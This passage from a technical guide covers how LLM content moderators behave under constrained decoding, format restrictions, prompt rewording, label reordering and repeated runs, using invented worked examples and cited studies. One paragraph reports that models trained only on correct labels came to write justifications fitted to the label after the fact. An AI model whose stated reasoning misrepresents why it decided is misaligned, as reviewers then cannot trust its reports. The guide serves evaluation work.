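| First token of the reply | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| "S0" (safe) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
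| "S8" (rude) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Start of a refusal | 0.50 | 0 |

Z is 0.50, so both allowed probabilities double. At temperature zero, the model would refuse without the mask but answers "safe" with it. The higher probability of S0 is not further evidence that the post is harmless, because S0 is still one and a half times as probable as S8. But the program receives an ordinary label, with nothing to show that the model would otherwise have refused.

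If the model's provider exposes token probabilities, the program can record the total probability of the allowed tokens before masking the rest, and send posts with a low total to a person. It should also record the most probable blocked token, because a low total can also mean that the model was about to write a code fence.

Labels that take several tokens can go wrong in a different way. In another invented case, the mask uses label names instead of codes, and someone posts an advertisement for a dubious investment channel. The best available label is "other-unsafe". The model gives the first token "self" a probability of 60 percent and "other" 40 percent. After "self", it gives 90 percent to "-promotion", which isn't one of the platform's labels, and 10 percent to "-harm". After "other", it gives 90 percent to "-unsafe" and the rest to invalid endings.

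Both first tokens can begin a valid label, so the mask leaves their probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. If the model then starts with "self", the mask blocks "-promotion" and leaves "self-harm" as the only valid label. The model therefore labels an advertisement as self-harm because "self-promotion" and "self-harm" start with the same word.

The alternative is to condition on valid answers, which means comparing the probabilities of complete labels:

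| Label | Without a mask | Step-by-step masking | Conditioning on valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| self-harm | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.06 / 0.42 = 0.14 |
| other-unsafe | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.36 / 0.42 = 0.86 |

Conditioning gives the same result as repeatedly sampling answers from the model and discarding the invalid ones. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) note in *The Format Tax* that exact conditioning is intractable in general, because a long text can have an enormous number of valid versions. It is easy for a moderation prompt with eleven labels, because software can compute the probability of each complete label and rescale the eleven probabilities to sum to one. Short codes also avoid most of the difficulty, because a model that has written "S" will seldom continue with anything but a number.

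### Reading the probabilities directly

Once software has computed the label probabilities, the model doesn't need to write an answer. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a similar approach at Meta in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. They read the probability that a post violates a policy and flag the post if that probability reaches a threshold. They set the threshold on separate labelled posts to reach a chosen precision or recall.

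This brings back the adjustable threshold of the older classifiers, but the threshold has to be set. Majumdar and colleagues left the small safety model Shieldstral at its default of 0.5, and it flagged far too many posts. Its recall on random posts was 0.96 and its precision 0.07, so a higher threshold might have removed many wrongful flags with only a modest loss of recall.

Some providers don't expose the probabilities, so the method can't be used with their models. A probability of 0.9 also may not mean the model is right nine times in ten, and checking this requires labelled posts.

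### Whether a fixed format lowers accuracy

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether restricting a model's answer format makes it worse at the task. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, with answers in ordinary prose or in formats such as JSON. On the reasoning tasks, accuracy usually fell as the format became stricter. JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON but not any particular fields, generally did worst.

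Part of this loss had little to do with masking. On one task, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason, so the model answered without reasoning first. On maths problems, Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 87 to 23 percent when the prompt specified the JSON fields, but 60 percent of its JSON replies to those problems failed to parse, so bad formatting probably caused most of the drop. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 75 to 49 percent in the same comparison with almost no parse errors, so parsing doesn't explain everything.

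On the classification tasks, which are closer to moderation, JSON mode did about as well as the other formats and sometimes better. With it, Gemini 1.5 Flash improved markedly at choosing among 49 medical diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that narrowing the set of possible answers reduces mistakes. All five models are now out of date, so the paper is useful mainly because it started the debate.

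*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. It compared six constrained decoding systems on nearly 10,000 JSON schemas, which formally describe the fields and values a reply may contain. In its tests on actual tasks, constrained decoding consistently improved accuracy, by up to 4 percent, even on maths problems with very little structure to enforce.

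A result from February 2026 seemed to show the opposite. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, Matveev (2026) asked 21 models to write given data, such as an order with two products, as JSON. Hermes-4-405B got 92.5 percent right on the first attempt with an ordinary request, but only 35 percent in JSON mode.

This striking drop is based on only four pieces of data, which each model wrote out ten times at temperature zero. Correct replies fell from 37 to 14 out of 40, but those 40 were nearly repeats of the same four. Most of the other models changed by a few points or not at all. The smaller Hermes-4 model also fell, from 75 to 37.5 percent, which suggests a problem with that family or with how the provider served it. One weak model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, rose from 0 to 75 percent.

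Lee and colleagues did the most to separate the possible causes. They compared free text with two structured conditions, one in which the prompt only requested a format and one in which a mask also enforced it. Across six open-weight models and three reasoning tests, the request alone lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. The effect was statistically significant in 39 combinations of model, test and format, and 36 of those already showed it without the mask.

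Newer closed models lost almost nothing when asked for a specific format, and some improved. The exception was GPT-5.4 nano under enforced formats other than JSON. On maths problems, it lost 59 points when a mask enforced XML (another structured text format) but gained two with enforced JSON, so a team using that model has good reason to stay with JSON.

A small average loss in accuracy can also hide many changed answers. About a quarter of the answers that were correct in free text became wrong in a structured format, with or without the mask. The net losses were much smaller because other answers changed from wrong to right. A platform that changes its answer format should therefore compare individual labels as well as the overall score.

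### What the October proof settles

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues proved that masking does no harm under certain conditions. Let P be the probability that the model writes the correct answer without a mask. Let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the share of probability that the mask allows at each token along that answer. With the mask, the probability of the correct answer becomes

P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … )

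None of the shares can exceed 1, so the result can't be lower than P. It is higher whenever the mask blocks a token that the model might have written on the way to the correct answer. At temperature zero, the mask can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one either, because it blocks none of the tokens that spell the correct answer.

The proof depends on these assumptions:

- The prompt, the required format and any reasoning before the answer are the same with and without the mask.
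- The mask allows the correct answer.
- At every step, at least one allowed token has a probability above zero.
- An answer that the program can't parse counts as wrong.

The advertisement example shows how limited the guarantee is. Masking raises the probability of the correct label, "other-unsafe", from 0.36 to 0.40, consistent with the proof, but it also raises the probability of "self-harm" from 0.06 to 0.60. The proof compares masking only with not masking, and conditioning on valid answers would have been far better than either.

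For moderation, the proof's most important assumption is that an unparseable answer, such as a refusal, is as bad as a wrong label. A sensible platform won't treat them as equal, because it can send unanswered posts to a person. Suppose the correct label in the earlier refusal example is S8. Masking raises its probability from 0.20 to 0.40, so the mask helps by the proof's measure. But if unanswered posts go to a person who is right nine times in ten, the platform gets the post right with probability 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.9, or 0.65, without the mask and only 0.40 with it, because the person never sees the masked answer's post.

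Given the proof's assumptions, most of the earlier results are consistent with it. The gains in JSONSchemaBench are what one would expect from the proof. The losses Tam and colleagues found don't contradict it, because they compared different prompts and formats, and sometimes the format put the answer before the reasoning. The proof implies only that the mask didn't cause the losses where everything else stayed the same. It also doesn't cover the 1.6 points in *The Format Tax*, where the models reasoned inside the format, so the mask could change the reasoning, and the scoring recovered answers from replies that didn't parse.

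The Hermes result is harder to explain. Matveev used the same prompt with and without JSON mode, so accuracy should not have collapsed if the other assumptions had also held. One of them probably failed. For instance, the plain replies may have contained text before the JSON that the validator accepted but the mask blocked. Matveev attributes the collapse to the constraints pushing the model onto poor sequences of tokens, but the benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

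None of these experiments is about moderation, and there seems to be no published moderation test that changes only the mask. Palla and colleagues report no results without constrained decoding. The nearest substitute is a small experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which four models had to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". Restricting the reply to those two words left accuracy unchanged for three models and raised it by 0.2 points for the fourth. The models already followed the instruction, so the mask blocked almost nothing.

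Giving a post a single moderation label is more like labelling film reviews than solving a maths problem, so I expect a mask to have little effect on the labels, except on posts that the model would otherwise refuse to label. Film reviews provoke few refusals, so they are a poor test of that case. A platform can check by running its test posts through the same prompt with and without the mask, then reading every post whose result changed.

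### Reasoning before the label

A model generates text from left to right, so only what comes before the label can influence it. A schema that includes a field for the reason should therefore put it before the label and enforce that order. JSON mode alone does not enforce the order, as the GPT-3.5 replies showed.

Majumdar and colleagues request the label first and ask for an explanation only in a later message, so the explanation can't have changed the decision. Five of the ten open-weight models were reasoning models, which still wrote out their working before the visible reply, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. The other five gave the label straight away.

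A model can reason inside a JSON field, but this is awkward because the mask then applies to the whole text. Nguyen and colleagues compared this with a method that lets the model reason freely and applies the mask only to the final answer. When the task was to join the last letters of four names, Llama 3 8B got 2 percent right when it reasoned inside the JSON and 54 percent when it reasoned freely first. Qwen3.5 27B got 93 and 95 percent, so the choice of method matters much less with a strong model.

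Switching the mask on late added fewer than 15 tokens per reply. The other common method, a second call in which a model converts the free-form answer into JSON, nearly doubled the number of tokens. Lee and colleagues found that separating reasoning from formatting, through either a second call or hidden reasoning, recovered most of the accuracy lost to structured formats.

Whether moderation needs reasoning depends on the post. A model has to combine the caption, the picture and an exception in the policy to recognise that the caption "two years today since I last hurt myself" changes the meaning of a photograph. An explicit picture with no caption requires much less reasoning. Reasoning also takes longer. With the full Bluesky policy, the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL took 0.34 seconds for a post with text and one image, and the reasoning version took 3.22 seconds.

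Reasoning also makes label probabilities less useful. The reasoning text usually contains the conclusion before the model generates the label, so the probability of "violation" is close to 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues found that these scores ranked posts poorly by likelihood of violation, which makes it hard to choose a threshold.

One remedy for overconfident probabilities is to have the model reason about the same post several times and average the results. Suppose five attempts give violation probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.02. Each looks certain on its own, but the average is 0.60, which correctly shows that the post is a close call. The temperature must be above zero so that the attempts can differ, and five attempts cost about five times as much as one.

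A model's written reasoning isn't a dependable record of why it chose a label. When Liu and colleagues rewarded models only for correct labels during training, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The models increasingly wrote justifications to fit the label instead of reasoning towards it. A reviewer can use the explanation to find the relevant part of a post, but should check the label against the policy.

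### Choosing the fields

The simplest schema has one field whose value must be one of the permitted codes, which also makes it the easiest to enforce and score. If a post can carry several labels, the designer can ask for a list of codes or a separate true-or-false answer for each policy.

A list of the labels that apply is shorter than a true-or-false field for every label, but it can be contradictory or ambiguous. A list containing both S0 and S8 would mark a post as both safe and rude, and an empty list could mean "safe" or "no answer". The program should reject both kinds of reply. True-or-false fields require the model to judge every label, but each field is another chance to flag a harmless post.

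The prompt that Liu and colleagues print has one field for each policy and another for the overall conclusion, so the conclusion can contradict the other answers. If the conclusion follows from those answers by a fixed rule, ordinary code can compute it and the model needn't supply it.

The example prompt asks for true or false, but the sample reply puts the values in quotation marks, which makes them text. Many programming languages treat any non-empty text as true, so code that only tests whether the value is true would treat "false" as a violation. A schema can prevent this by requiring a proper true-or-false value.

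The schema should use the same label names as the prompt. In the film-review experiment, Nguyen and colleagues also tried a mask that blocked "Positive" and "Negative", the labels the prompt asked for, and allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. A team that defines "rude" in its policy but makes the model answer "incivility" might lose accuracy in the same way.

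Software support is another reason to keep the schema simple. Geng and colleagues found that the best system for constrained decoding handled about twice as many real schemas as the worst. OpenAI's and Google's commercial systems accepted fewer schemas than the open-source ones, but were very reliable on those they accepted. Lists of permitted values, the usual way to specify labels, could take one system, Outlines, between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process. A platform can often process its schema once and reuse the result, but it should test the schema before relying on it.

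Constrained decoding can speed up the replies themselves. Where the format allows only one continuation, such as the name of the next field, software can insert it without running the model. In one set of tests, a system called Guidance cut the time per token from 15.4 to 6.4 milliseconds this way.

A model generates the value in a confidence field as text, just as it generates the label. In the Bluesky format, the confidence score comes after the label, so it can't change the decision. A score of 4 doesn't mean the label has an 80 percent chance of being correct, so a platform should measure how often labels with each score are correct before it uses the scores to make decisions.

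An "unsure" option lets the model avoid choosing a label, but adding it to the mask isn't enough. Suppose that, in the refusal example, "unsure" has a probability of 0.05 and the refusal 0.45, with S0 and S8 as before. After masking, "unsure" has 0.09 and S0 has 0.55, so the answer is still "safe". Masking divides the refusal's probability among the permitted answers in proportion to their existing probabilities, so most of it goes to the labels that were already likely. The prompt also has to explain when "unsure" is the right answer, for example when the verdict depends on an earlier message that the model wasn't given.

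If the model can answer "unsure", the platform has to score that as a separate outcome, because dropping those posts from the results would overstate the model's performance.

### Counting missing answers

Some posts get no label regardless of the schema. When the prompt used written rules, neither GPT-5.6 nor any of the open-weight models in ModerationBench refused a request, and Gemini 3.5 refused at most 0.7 percent of the moderated posts. When the prompt used examples, the Google filter described earlier blocked up to 11.4 percent of them. Constrained decoding can't produce a label for a blocked post because the prompt never reaches the model.

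Posts labelled sexual, porn or nudity made up half of the refusals, and self-harm and figurative posts made up another 23 percent. An evaluation that leaves out unanswered posts therefore underrepresents these categories.

How much missing answers matter depends on how one counts them. In an invented set of 1,000 posts, 840 are unsafe. The model fails to answer for 114 posts, 100 of them unsafe. Among the rest, it correctly flags 718 of 740 unsafe posts and wrongly flags 90 of 146 safe ones.

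| Treatment of missing answers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the score | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Counted as safe | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Counted as flagged | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

If the live system would leave an unanswered post visible, the evaluation should count the post as safe and report the lower recall that results. If the system would hide the post until someone looks at it, the evaluation should count it as flagged. Counting it as flagged hardly affects precision here because most of the unanswered posts are unsafe, but precision would fall if more of them were harmless. If a person decides every unanswered post, the evaluation should ideally report the share of posts the model answered, its score on those posts, and the overall score, including the person's decisions.

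It also helps to record why each answer is missing, since different causes need different fixes. A blocked prompt may need different filter settings, fewer explicit example pictures or another model. A malformed reply may only need a better parser. A reply that stops halfway has probably reached its length limit, and constrained decoding can't complete it. In the eight-name task, 6 percent of the replies from Qwen3.5 27B still failed to parse with constrained decoding, probably because they reached the limit.

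Sending the same request again at temperature zero will often produce the same failure. Matveev instead gave the model its faulty output and an error message, up to three times, and Hermes-4-405B's score rose from 35 to 100 percent. A moderator can't expect the same success, because the benchmark had the correct data and started a repair whenever the output differed from it. A live system can detect invalid JSON but not a well-formed reply with the wrong label.

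Asking the model to repair a badly formatted reply can change the decision as well as the format. If the first reply was "S8" inside a code fence and the second is a clean "S0", the program should keep both replies and send the post to a person.

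## Testing whether decisions survive changes in wording and order

A score on a test set applies only to the exact prompt tested. The team could have written the same rules as bullet points instead of paragraphs, or listed the rule on threats before the rule on nudity, and neither choice should affect whether a post stays up. If either does, some users will have posts removed because of a layout choice that nobody regarded as policy.

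### A test procedure

A platform can check for this with the labelled posts it already has:

1. Run the current prompt at least three times without changing anything. Labels that change between these runs are noise, and the effect of any rewording has to be larger than that.
2. Write four or five versions of the prompt with the same rules, such as a shorter one, one with bullet points and one in plainer language. A policy expert should compare them line by line, because it is easy to lose an exception while rewording.
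3. Change the order of the labels in two separate ways. First list the definitions in a different order, but let each label keep its code. Then restore the order and reassign the codes, so that S8 might mean "threat" instead of "rude".
4. Run every version on the same posts, and save each post's label as well as the precision, recall and F1.
5. Count the posts whose label differs from the one they got with the original prompt. Their share of all posts is the flip rate.

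When violations are rare, the flip rate should be reported alongside the percentage of flagged posts on which the versions disagree. Suppose two versions each flag 40 of 1,000 posts, and 25 of those posts are the same. Their decisions differ on 30 posts, a flip rate of only 3 percent. But those 30 are more than half of the 55 posts that at least one version flagged.

*An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) is a good example to follow for the first step, although it covers software issue reports. It ran each combination of model and prompt three times and recorded the share of the 428 reports that got the same label every time. It also used Cochran's Q, a statistical test of whether the rate of correct answers differs between runs. The test can miss label changes that cancel out, so it can't replace counting them.

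### Equal scores, different decisions

Palla and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind on a moderation prompt. They used the 2,115 playlist requests mentioned earlier, which users of a music platform had typed. The platform's moderators helped label the requests, and the paper reports on six categories: not violating, harm, self-harm, hate, sexual content and jailbreak (an attempt to get round a model's safety rules). GPT-4o-mini classified the requests with the original policy text and with five rewordings, and the researchers averaged the accuracy of each version over five runs.

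| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| Punctuated | Only the punctuation |
| Structured | Bullet points and sections |
| Concise | Shorter phrasing |
| Verbose | Longer, more elaborate phrasing |
| Annotator-friendly | Plain language for human readers |

The structured version was the most accurate and the verbose version the least. Writing the policy in XML, YAML or JSON instead of plain text also changed accuracy.

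However, the rewordings don't all mean quite the same thing. The original hate policy covers prompts that incite violence or hatred, while the verbose one covers prompts that "have the potential to incite" them, which is broader. Some of the verbose version's errors may therefore come from its meaning rather than its length. A line-by-line comparison should catch this kind of slip.

The punctuated and concise versions had almost identical accuracy, at 0.7890 and 0.7897, but their accuracy within individual categories differed, so they must have decided some requests differently. When two prompts or models are equally accurate overall but disagree about individual cases, this is called predictive multiplicity. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) uses the term "prompt multiplicity" when only the prompt differs.

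Simple arithmetic shows how large the disagreement could be. Two prompts can give a request different labels only if at least one of them is wrong. If their accuracies are *a* and *b*, the share of such requests is at most

(1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*)

Two prompts that are each 79 percent accurate can disagree on at most 21 + 21, or 42 percent, of requests, which happens if they never get the same request wrong. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they can agree on every request. If their errors were independent, one would be right and the other wrong on 2 × 0.79 × 0.21, or about 33 percent, of requests. The true figure is probably well below 33 percent, because hard requests tend to be hard under any wording, but Palla and colleagues don't report it. They also don't report how many labels changed between runs of the same prompt, so part of the difference between categories could be noise.

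In a further experiment, they expanded the policy from one-line descriptions to full guidelines in several steps. Average accuracy rose unevenly, with individual categories improving at some steps and getting worse at others. One reason may be that some steps also removed text. In the printed hate policy, a clause about slurs appears in an early version, is missing from the next two and returns in the last. It is also quite possible that a long policy helps with some rules more than others, so a team that adds a paragraph should check every category, not only the one it concerns.

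GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model. Palla and colleagues also tried larger models and found that wording affected them less, but still affected them. Even with the most capable models, accuracy on hate was about five points higher with the annotator-friendly version than with the structured one, although the two versions had nearly the same average accuracy.

### Exchanging two letters

A smaller change produced the largest effects in *Safety-Flag* (Hu, September 2026), a benchmark that combines seven existing safety datasets into a single task. Each dataset contributed about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful. The items include toxic statements about groups, conversations with chatbots, descriptions of immoral actions, and harmless questions that sound dangerous. The model had to answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to leave it alone, and state its confidence.

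Hu tested six open-weight general-purpose models and, for reference, two models from OpenAI and a reasoning model. This table shows most of them, with false-alarm and miss rates in place of precision and recall. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that a model flagged, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items that it did not flag.

| Model | Accuracy | False alarms | Misses |
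|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86% | 19% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 86% | 10% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 15% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 40% | 10% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 68% | 10% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 85% | 8% |

Llama flagged nearly everything, including a remark that coming out to one's parents was hard but freeing. OLMo did the opposite and allowed a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. Hu calls this difference "error direction". A model over-flags if its false-alarm rate is higher than its miss rate, and under-flags if its miss rate is higher.

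Hu also ran four specialised safety models, called guards, on six of the datasets. Their false alarm rates were 4 to 19 percent, compared with an average of 33 percent for the general-purpose models, but they missed 11 to 50 percent of the harmful items. ShieldGemma, which missed half, has a policy that covers only four types of harm.

Error direction looked like a fixed trait of each model. It stayed the same when Hu changed the random seed or dropped any one dataset. For four models and three datasets, Hu then tried two changes to the prompt. One reworded the instruction, and the other exchanged the letters, so that (B) meant "flag". These are some of the results, with false alarms first and misses second:

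| Model and dataset | Original | Letters exchanged | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless-but-alarming questions | 0.97 / 0.00 | 0.33 / 0.03 | 0.49 / 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B, immoral actions | 0.26 / 0.06 | 0.04 / 0.46 | 0.30 / 0.06 |
| OLMo-2-7B, immoral actions | 0.03 / 0.80 | 0.73 / 0.02 | 0.06 / 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, immoral actions | 0.12 / 0.47 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.12 / 0.51 |

Swapping the letters reversed the direction of error in four of the twelve combinations, two with Gemma and two with OLMo. It also raised Llama's accuracy on the first dataset from about 52 to 82 percent. Much of Llama's apparent tendency to over-flag was therefore a bias toward answering (A).

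Rewording the prompt reversed the direction of error in only one of twelve cases, but direction is a coarse measure. The reworded prompt halved Llama's false alarms in the first row, yet Hu counts this as no change because the model still over-flagged.

OLMo's result on immoral actions is an extreme case of predictive multiplicity. The dataset has 94 immoral actions and 106 acceptable ones, so OLMo's accuracy was about 61 percent with the original letters and 60 percent with the new ones. But its error rates moved so much that at least 147 of the 200 decisions must have changed, which a team that checked only accuracy would have missed.

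Hu exchanged the letters of the two options, and the test can't fully separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a place in the list. According to a summary of earlier research in *GYROval* (2026), the letter usually matters more. Either way, there is a simple correction if the software can read the model's probabilities. Work with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. Suppose the post itself contributes *s* to the log-odds of flagging, and the model's liking for (A) contributes *c*. Then:

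- when (A) means "flag", the log-odds of flagging are *s* + *c*
- when (B) means "flag", they are *s* − *c*
- the average of the two is *s*

For a harmless post with *s* = −1 and a model with *c* = 2, the probability of flagging is 73 percent in the first arrangement and 5 percent in the second. Averaging the log-odds gives 27 percent, so the post stays up. The correction doubles the number of calls and assumes that the preference is equally strong for every post.

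Averaging makes decisions more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that averaging each order with its reverse lowered the flip rate, partly because the models then settled on the same wrong answer.

### Whether the confidence can be trusted

A moderator is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of the decisions it makes with 80 percent confidence are correct. Hu measured this with expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting decisions into ten groups by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, with larger groups counting for more. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

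All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Their calibration errors, based on the probabilities of the two letters, ranged from 0.126 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.368 for Llama. OLMo missed more than half of the harmful items, but its calibration error was only 0.127 because its confidence was also lower. Good calibration therefore doesn't justify choosing a moderator that makes too many mistakes.

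Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides the log-odds by a single number *T*, chosen using labelled items. This *T* is separate from the temperature setting that controls randomness in the answers. The best *T* was 9.0 for Llama, which lowers a confidence of 99 percent to about 62 percent, and 2.7 for OLMo, which lowers it to about 85 percent. The correction cut calibration error to between a third and a sixth of its original size.

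Dividing by *T* doesn't change any labels, because a positive number stays positive. Llama would still flag 85 percent of harmless items, but with less confidence. Hu also fitted *T* on a set in which half the items were harmful. As with precision, the result wouldn't carry over to ordinary traffic, so a platform has to calibrate on a realistic mix of posts. It should probably recalibrate whenever it edits the prompt, because rewording an instruction can change the decisions substantially.

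For all six models, stated confidence (a number from 1 to 10) was better calibrated than the letter probabilities. But the letter probabilities better separated likely mistakes from safe decisions, which matters more when choosing posts for human review. If people took over the half of the items with the least confident decisions, Qwen2.5-32B's error rate on the rest would fall from 13.6 to 4.4 percent. OLMo's would fall only from 32 to 25 percent, because many of its mistakes have high confidence.

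### Tests on newer models

The models in Hu's letter test have seven to nine billion parameters and date from 2024, so a platform wouldn't choose them today. There seems to be no published test of whether swapping the label codes in a moderation prompt changes a current frontier model's decisions. The closest evidence, from other classification tasks, is mixed.

In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models 200 sentences from film reviews to rate from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Reversing the scale, so that 1 meant "very positive", changed between 8.5 percent (GPT-5.4) and 19.5 percent (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick) of the ratings. Reordering the 25 labelled examples in the prompt changed 10 to 33 percent of ratings, and moving some or all of them below the sentence being rated changed 61.5 percent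 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A platform that puts example posts in its prompt should therefore test their order and placement too.

A moderator would probably see lower rates than these for its label codes. Neighbouring ratings such as "negative" and "very negative" are easy to confuse, and a scale on which 1 is the best score is unconventional, whereas a code such as S8 has no usual association with rudeness or its absence. Wang and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning, which may have raised the rates.

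By contrast, *Maya a1* (2026) rotated the list of options through every starting point in three small classification tasks and found almost no effect in Gemma 4. The answer changed for 0.9 percent of 106 items, 2.4 percent of 82 and none of 58. But Gemma was between 96.6 and 99.4 percent accurate on these tasks, so few of its answers could have changed. *Bits or permutations?* cites another study in which order effects were detectable only when a model's accuracy was between about 60 and 95 percent. A model's accuracy is much more likely to fall in that range on rude and intolerant posts than on press releases.

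Larger models and step-by-step reasoning seem to reduce the effect of answer order. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that moved the correct answer among the four places in a multiple-choice question. With a direct answer and no examples, accuracy varied by 15.3 points for the tiny Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered DeepSeek-V4's variation to 1.5 points but left GPT-5.2's unchanged. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's accuracy still varied by 20.8 points with reasoning, so a platform should run the order test separately in each language it moderates.

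### Why ModerationBench found so little change

Majumdar and colleagues report much greater stability. Across their four levels of policy detail, 95 percent of Gemma 4's flag decisions on random posts and 96 percent of Qwen 3.5's stayed the same. This is compatible with Hu's results for two reasons.

The first is that most random posts, such as a photograph of someone's lunch, are plainly safe under any wording. With the full policy, Gemma 4 judged 97 percent of random posts correctly, and by the formula above, two prompts with that accuracy can disagree on at most 6 percent. Half of Hu's items were harmful, and many of the others were included because they look harmful.

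The 5 percent of posts whose decisions changed is also large compared with the share Gemma flags. It is about 50 posts in a thousand, while the full-policy prompt flagged only 38. Every post that changed was flagged at some level of detail, and at most 38 can have been flagged at every level. So more than half of the posts that Gemma flagged at one or more levels were not flagged at another. The same calculation for Qwen 3.5 gives slightly more than half.

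The second reason is that Majumdar and colleagues tested the effect of adding rules and left the codes alone. A model biased towards S8 would have had the same bias at every level, so the comparison couldn't reveal it. Added rules are also meant to change some decisions, and many of the flips probably corrected the over-flagging under the bare definitions. A high flip rate between two wordings of the same rule can't be explained this way, because the decisions should stay the same.

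Majumdar and colleagues examined the exact labels given to moderated posts, where decisions are harder. Most labels stayed the same as the policy grew, and those that changed mainly switched to related ones, such as from one kind of sexual content to another. "Rude" and "sexual" were the least stable, and Gemma 4 changed fewer labels than Qwen 3.5. Moderated and near-moderated posts would be the best ones for testing rewordings and new codes.

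### Repeating the same prompt

Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee repeatable results. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which changes with the server's load, can slightly alter the rounding in the model's arithmetic. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab identifies this varying load as the main reason identical requests get different answers (reported in Willison, 2025). The rounding differences are tiny, so they should matter only when two labels are almost equally probable.

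Overall scores hardly change between repeated runs. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) ran five open-weight models five times each at temperature zero, and the standard deviation of their scores never exceeded 0.008. For Gemma 4, it was at most 0.002 on two of the datasets. Individual decisions can still flip between runs without changing the score if the flips cancel out, and the study doesn't count these flips.

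Higher temperatures can add considerable noise. When Wang and colleagues ran the same film-review prompt twice at a temperature of 0.7, between 0 and 16 percent of the ratings changed, depending on the model. For four of the ten models, reversing the scale changed no more ratings than this noise could explain. Without the repeated run, all the changes would have seemed to come from reversing the scale.

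The noise is concentrated in a few items. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers to a question, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts went against the majority. For half of the questions it was at most about 5 percent, but for one it was 56 percent, which was possible because the models could also declare a tie. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so these figures include order effects as well as noise.

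One remedy is to take a majority vote over several runs. In Yagubyan's data, it took an average of 11 runs to match the verdict of all 50 with 95 percent probability. Voting works well for a post that the model labels "rude" in 90 percent of runs, since the majority of three runs will be "rude" 97 percent of the time. For a post that it labels "rude" in 60 percent of runs, the majority of even 11 runs will be "rude" only 75 percent of the time. It makes more sense to send such a close call to a person than to keep asking the model.

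Repeated runs can also reveal which decisions are close. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) classified each passage from police incident logs five times at temperature 0.7 for this purpose. If the provider exposes token probabilities, though, a single run may do better. In Hu's comparison, the letter probabilities identified likely mistakes better than agreement among five answers did, for all six models.

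### Changes that should alter the decision

The test also needs a few edits that ought to change the label, because a model that never changes its decisions may be ignoring changes to the rules. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that models that can recognise risky images often fail to revise their decision when a different policy applies to the same image.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested small models by deleting only the rule that an unsafe text had broken, which made the text permissible. Qwen3-4B then changed its verdict to "safe" for 64 percent of the texts, and for 82 percent when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained specially to apply written policies, changed its verdict for only 36 percent. Its accuracy also fell from 81.7 to 74.2 percent when the researchers shuffled the list of rules, which should have had no effect.

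A platform can build the same pair of checks from its own policy. In the Bluesky prompt, deleting the exception for exasperation should change the label of the post about the train outside Leeds from S0 to S8. Restoring the exception should return the label to S0, and moving "rude" to the top of the list should then leave it unchanged.

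## Reading the pattern of errors

A confusion matrix is a table that compares the model's labels with the reference labels. It helps you find the sentence in the prompt that needs changing, which you can't do from precision and recall alone. This invented example covers 500 posts and five labels. Each row contains the posts to which the annotators gave one label, and the columns show how the model labeled them.

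| Annotators' label | Safe | Rude | Threat | Sexual | Porn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 310 | 24 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 350 |
| Rude | 9 | 38 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Threat | 6 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Sexual | 2 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 17 | 40 |
| Porn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 29 | 30 |

The 414 posts on the diagonal are correct. The other 86 are mistakes of different kinds:

- 40 wrong flags, in the rest of the "safe" row
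- 17 misses, in the rest of the "safe" column
- 29 confusions between one unsafe label and another, everywhere else

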